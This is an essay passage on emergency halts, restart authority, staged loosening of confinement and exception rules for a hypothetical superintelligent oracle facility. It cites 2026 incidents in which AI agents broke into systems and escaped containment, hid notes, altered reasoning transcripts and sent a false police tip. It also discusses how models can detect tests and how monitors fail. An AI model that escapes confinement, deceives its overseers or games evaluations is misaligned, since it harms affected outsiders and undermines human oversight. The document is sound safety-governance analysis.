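The draft treaty doesn't list appointing or dismissing the people who control access to the AI as major decisions. These would presumably be ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone. If the invented facility belonged to such a project, appointing or dismissing any of its five gatekeepers should require the consent of six of the nine founders, so that no single country could fill the posts with its own people. Supervisors could still suspend a gatekeeper immediately.

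## Stopping, restarting and relaxing confinement

Whoever owns the oracle, someone must be able to stop it quickly, and the owner must decide in advance who may restart it. People make such decisions badly in an emergency, when they know only part of what has happened and some fear being blamed.

### The emergency procedure

The invented facility could fix these steps and time limits before it asks the first question:

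| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Call a halt | Any of the 20 staff, or either inspector | At once, with no reason needed until the machine is off |
| Cut the power | Whoever called the halt, using a switch outside the machine room | 10 seconds |
| Tell the overseers | An automatic message goes to the supervisors, the inspectors and the public body that appoints the inspectors | One minute |
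| Hold and recall answers | The gatekeepers freeze pending answers and phone everyone who has a recent one | One hour |
| Warn anyone who may come to harm | The supervisors, or the public body if they fail to | 24 hours |
| Investigate | Someone from outside the facility whom the public body names | Two weeks for a first report |
| Restart | The public body, after reading the report | No deadline |

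Any one person can stop the oracle, just as any one gatekeeper can hold back an answer. They explain why only afterwards, because if they had to give a reason first, colleagues could dispute it while the oracle kept running. The facility shouldn't punish anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith.

Cutting the power destroys whatever is in the machine's memory, which an investigator might have wanted. But the logs are already stored elsewhere, and leaving a possibly hostile system running to collect evidence would be much worse than losing the memory. The power should also go off automatically unless someone renews it every hour, so that an oracle that persuaded the staff to do nothing would still stop. If each of the 200 questions takes an hour, the machine needs to be on for less than 5 per cent of the six months.

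Halting the oracle does not undo the release of earlier answers. A laboratory may be halfway through making a batch of vaccine based on one of them when the oracle is shut down, so the gatekeepers need an up-to-date list of who has which answer and whom to call at any hour.

The investigator should rely on the tamper-proof log and be wary of help from other AI systems. Gioino reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, GovAI's Alan Chan called the AI tools investigators used to review the models' records "super, super unreliable". Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the models had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning.

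### Who may restart the oracle

The director should not decide when to restart, because the director loses money and reputation with every day of delay. Even an honest director may conclude that the fault was small and the repair sufficient, since most people judge their own work kindly. The staff who ran the oracle know most about it, so they should give evidence and propose repairs, but the decision should belong to someone who loses nothing if the oracle stays shut down. The person who called the halt shouldn't decide alone either, since they may want to prove the alarm was justified.

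In aviation, the regulator decides when a grounded aircraft can fly again. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing repeatedly predicted that it would return to service by the end of that year. In December the regulator told Boeing that its schedule was not realistic, and it kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020. If Boeing had made that decision, the 737 MAX would probably have flown again about a year earlier, with less work done on it.

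The oracle should restart only after the investigator has found the cause of the fault and someone who did not design the repair has tried hard to defeat it. If nobody can find the cause, the oracle stays off. This rule is severe for a project that may save lives, but a superintelligence could have caused an unexplained fault on purpose.

### Thirty-five seconds and two and a half hours

OpenAI has published the most precise figure for how fast a company can stop a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself breaks down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, explains that the 35-second delay occurs because the computers store permissions temporarily, and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.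 Staff can stop a job this way even if the researcher who wrote it forgot to include a stop function.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, the teams on call had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and otherwise had to pause the job. If the company used all of that time, the output would stop an hour and 35 seconds after detection, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the delay. The rule does at least rightly require a pause when the teams are still unsure.

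On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training contacted a chatbot outside its sealed environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours, nearly nine-tenths of the episode, before someone stopped it by hand. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a stop that took 35 seconds, the episode would have lasted less than 19 minutes.

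A facility should therefore use its drills to measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the machine stops, because a drill that begins with a supervisor's order to stop tests only the shutdown mechanism.

Even 35 seconds may be long for a superintelligence. At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, the system would have about 13 months to think in that time, and 114 years in an hour. Current models are nowhere near that ratio, and keepers can slow the hardware down. But a halt is a poor main defence against a fast system, because the keepers have to notice a problem before they can use it. It works best together with limits on what the oracle can do before anyone reacts.

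### Delays in noticing, stopping and telling

The incidents of 2026 involved separate delays in noticing the problem, stopping it and telling the people affected.

| Incident | Until someone noticed | From noticing to stopping | Until outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare statistics portal, June | Unclear | Unclear | About three months; the government learned of it in September |
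| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July | Monitoring raised no alarm; staff began to respond on 5 July, the day after an internal service failed | OpenAI paused the riskiest kinds of research job immediately after the incident | OpenAI had acknowledged it publicly by 21 July |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip, July | About two months, including the time taken to report it | Nothing left to stop | See the first delay |
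| An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot, 20 September | At most 15 minutes, plus 3 for a person to respond | Two and a half hours | Within a week |

The Hugging Face case shows what happens when a company removes one safeguard without adding another. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their hacking abilities. This made sense, because testers learn little about those abilities from a model that refuses to hack. But staff most need to watch a model when they are testing its dangerous abilities. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run that used tools.

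OpenAI staff noticed the trouble because something broke. Gioino reports that by then the agents had been passing notes to one another for months. A more careful system would probably have broken nothing, so an organisation can't count on breakages to reveal problems.

The people affected by the Medicare breach lost about three months in which they could have checked their own systems. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but the Australian government was better placed to check and could not do so until September. The police case was less serious. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that the tip concerned unsolved murders in Philadelphia and had been marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". If detectives had believed the tip, they could have spent those two months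 pursuing an innocent person.

Some disclosures took even longer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases that OpenAI published in September 2026, the earliest of which dated from October 2025. OpenAI then set deadlines for disclosure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company will publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations will generally take longer, but the company may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating.

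These deadlines are an improvement, but the cases with the least certain deadlines often involve harm to someone outside. There can be good reasons to delay publication, such as giving the victim time to fix a weakness before criminals hear of it, but none of them applies to telling the victim privately. The facility's procedure therefore requires a private warning within 24 hours, separate from any public report.

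OpenAI also has to decide whether each case deserves publication. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, and Fried and Sabin add that overruled employees can go to the company's senior leaders. A bad incident would embarrass those leaders most. At the facility, the switch automatically sends the message to the overseers, so nobody decides whether to tell them.

### The pauses of 2026

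On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had a critical level of hacking ability. Its *Preparedness Framework* had committed it to pausing development at that level, and it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

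Smaller jobs could resume one at a time once they met new security requirements, starting with safety research. Before its largest planned training run, OpenAI wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. The company set these conditions and judged whether it had met them. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

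The second pause followed the escape of 20 September and lasted until 1 October. It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume work after confirming that its repairs worked and running further attacks on them. According to 日本時事新聞, the company added two independent layers of barriers. TechSpot reports that the company would not resume training the model that escaped and would instead start a new run with better alignment. Starting again was a sensible precaution, because repairing the confinement does not change what the model has learned.

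In August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of November it had changed course. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

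Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Delaying one company has little effect on when a dangerous capability first appears if several others are close behind. For example, if a rival would reach it three days after Anthropic, delaying Anthropic by six weeks postpones it by only three days.

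The estimate measures only time, but Anthropic also wanted to make the model's weights harder to steal and its behaviour more reliable. A delay could be worthwhile for those reasons even if it gained the world no time. Outsiders can judge whether the delay succeeded only if Anthropic shows in January what it has improved.

In all three cases, the company whose work had stopped also decided when to restart. There's no evidence that either restarted too early, and both gave up valuable time when no law required it. But Boeing also meant to fix its aircraft, and it still misjudged how long that would take.

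### Loosening the limits in stages

A developer has to relax confinement at some point if it wants anyone to use its model. OpenAI does this in three stages, with a review before each move, and 日本時事新聞 explains how its safeguards change from one stage to the next:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
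| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, the company's source code and infrastructure | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and their systems | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

The most worrying step in relaxing a superintelligence's confinement is the move from research to use by staff, when OpenAI shifts from relying mainly on confinement to relying mainly on the model's own good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this changes the danger considerably, because the model can directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its AI. A hostile system at this stage would hardly need a public release to do harm. The public does not see the change, because no product has been released.

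Stages are useful because they expose a few people to a problem before many. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which the company gave to a limited group of staff. The staff ran into new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused their access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. The review before this stage had failed, but the harm was limited because few people had access, and the company was willing to withdraw it.

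After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using the model for research that aims to make later models more capable. Lotz describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. The wait adds about 16 per cent to a 90-day development cycle, but it would triple the length of each cycle if AI could one day produce its own successor in a week. The wait therefore matters most in the situation Anthropic fears, provided the company keeps to it when a rival has no such rule. For the wait to be useful, people must also examine the model during the two weeks and have the power to extend the wait if they find a problem.

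### Tests that the model may recognise

Each review depends on tests, and a system that recognises a test can behave well during it and badly afterwards. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary journeys. Engineers had programmed the cars to deceive, but an AI could come to behave the same way without anyone intending it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

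Suppose the keepers think there is a one in five chance that the oracle is hostile. A harmless oracle always passes their tests, and a hostile one that doesn't recognise them as tests passes one time in ten. If a hostile oracle never recognises the tests, a pass lowers the chance that the oracle is hostile to about 2 per cent. If it recognises them nine times in ten, and always passes when it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19 per cent. The keepers would then learn almost nothing from a pass, although the result would look the same to them in both cases.

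Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. Before giving a model to its staff, OpenAI replays records of past sessions with its coding tool and observes how the new model behaves. The facility could similarly add to its list 20 unmarked questions whose answers experts already know. This would catch an oracle that was careless or often dishonest, but one waiting for a better opportunity would answer all 20 correctly.

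The facility should therefore loosen its limits only by steps it can reverse. It could begin with questions whose possible answers experts have written out, move on to 500-word texts, and only then allow follow-up questions within a batch. Each move would need a new safety case and the two unanimous votes by the gatekeepers, and any serious halt would return the oracle to the first stage. The facility should never connect the oracle to an outside network solely because it has behaved well, because the facility could not reverse that step.

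### How small exceptions wear down a rule

An organisation can also loosen its limits without deciding to. The classic case is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On several flights before its last, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and they then judged the next flight by what they had already accepted. In 1985 a NASA manager made the seals a formal reason not to launch, then waived that restriction for every flight that followed.

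Extreme cold was forecast for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Managers at NASA objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, after which they withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Engineers who had opposed the launch said afterwards that managers had wanted them to prove it was unsafe, when the usual practice was to require proof that it was safe.

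The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for years and concluded in 1996 that the managers had not knowingly broken the rules. They had followed the procedures at almost every step, but what they counted as normal had shifted without their noticing, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. If she is right, a facility that looks only for rule-breakers will miss the problem, because the people involved can sincerely say they obeyed every rule.

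Small exceptions can add up to a change that nobody at the facility would have agreed to in one go. If the facility allows an answer to exceed its 500-word limit by 10 per cent, and the next request starts from the new figure, eight such exceptions more than double the limit, to 1,072 words.

Confinement creates pressure for exceptions because it takes resources such as computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. A researcher with a deadline can always name a job that seems safe enough to run without monitoring.

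### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies can also rewrite a rule openly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the commitments these policies share. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company withdrew this promise in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could be less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace.

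That is a serious argument, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days gives it some support. But a promise to pause matters only when rivals are still moving, so the argument would apply almost every time the promise required anything. Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise. The change seems to be in how close they were and how little governments had done to restrain them.

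Comparing this to *Challenger* would be unfair, because Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, and nine months later it delayed its training anyway. But outsiders could hold the company to its promise, and now they depend on its judgement. OpenAI kept its own rule and followed it in August, at least in part. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said at the time that the real test would be whether the framework held under commercial pressure. OpenAI has since paused training again and shelved a model, so the practice has held for a few months.

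### A written rule for exceptions

The facility can't simply forbid exceptions. Its rules will turn out to be wrong in places, and staff who have no legitimate way round a bad rule will find a secret one. It could adopt this rule before the oracle answers its first question:

1. Anyone who wants an exception asks in writing, naming the rule, the reason, and the single answer or task that the exception would cover.
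2. The person who asks has to show that the exception is safe. Nobody who objects has to show that it is dangerous.
3. Two supervisors and the public body must all agree. The director may argue for an exception but has no vote.
4. Nobody may rely on a reason that came from the oracle.
5. Anyone who switches off a safeguard for a test first puts another in its place, and an independent observer watches the whole test.
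6. Reviewers compare each request with the original rule, never with an earlier exception.
7. An exception ends after seven days, and nobody can renew it. A second request for the same exception counts as a proposal to change the rule, which can take effect only after the current 200 questions.
8. Nobody can grant an exception to the halt procedure, the logs, the waiting periods, or the number of people who must approve a release or wider access.

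Suppose that in the fourth month a chemist finds that a vaccine recipe will not fit safely into 500 words, because the warnings alone take up 150. The chemist asks for 650 words for that answer. The supervisors and the public body agree, and the limit returns to 500 for the next question. Two weeks later another chemist asks for the same increase for another recipe. This chemist may well be right that the limit is too low, but has to split the question in two or wait until the list is finished.

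The eighth clause will cause the most anger. If an outbreak begins while an answer is in its two-day wait, people may die who would have lived if the facility had released the answer immediately. The director will say so, and newspapers may too. The facility accepted that risk when it set the waiting period, when nobody was pressing it for an answer. If it makes one exception, every later request will be presented as an emergency.
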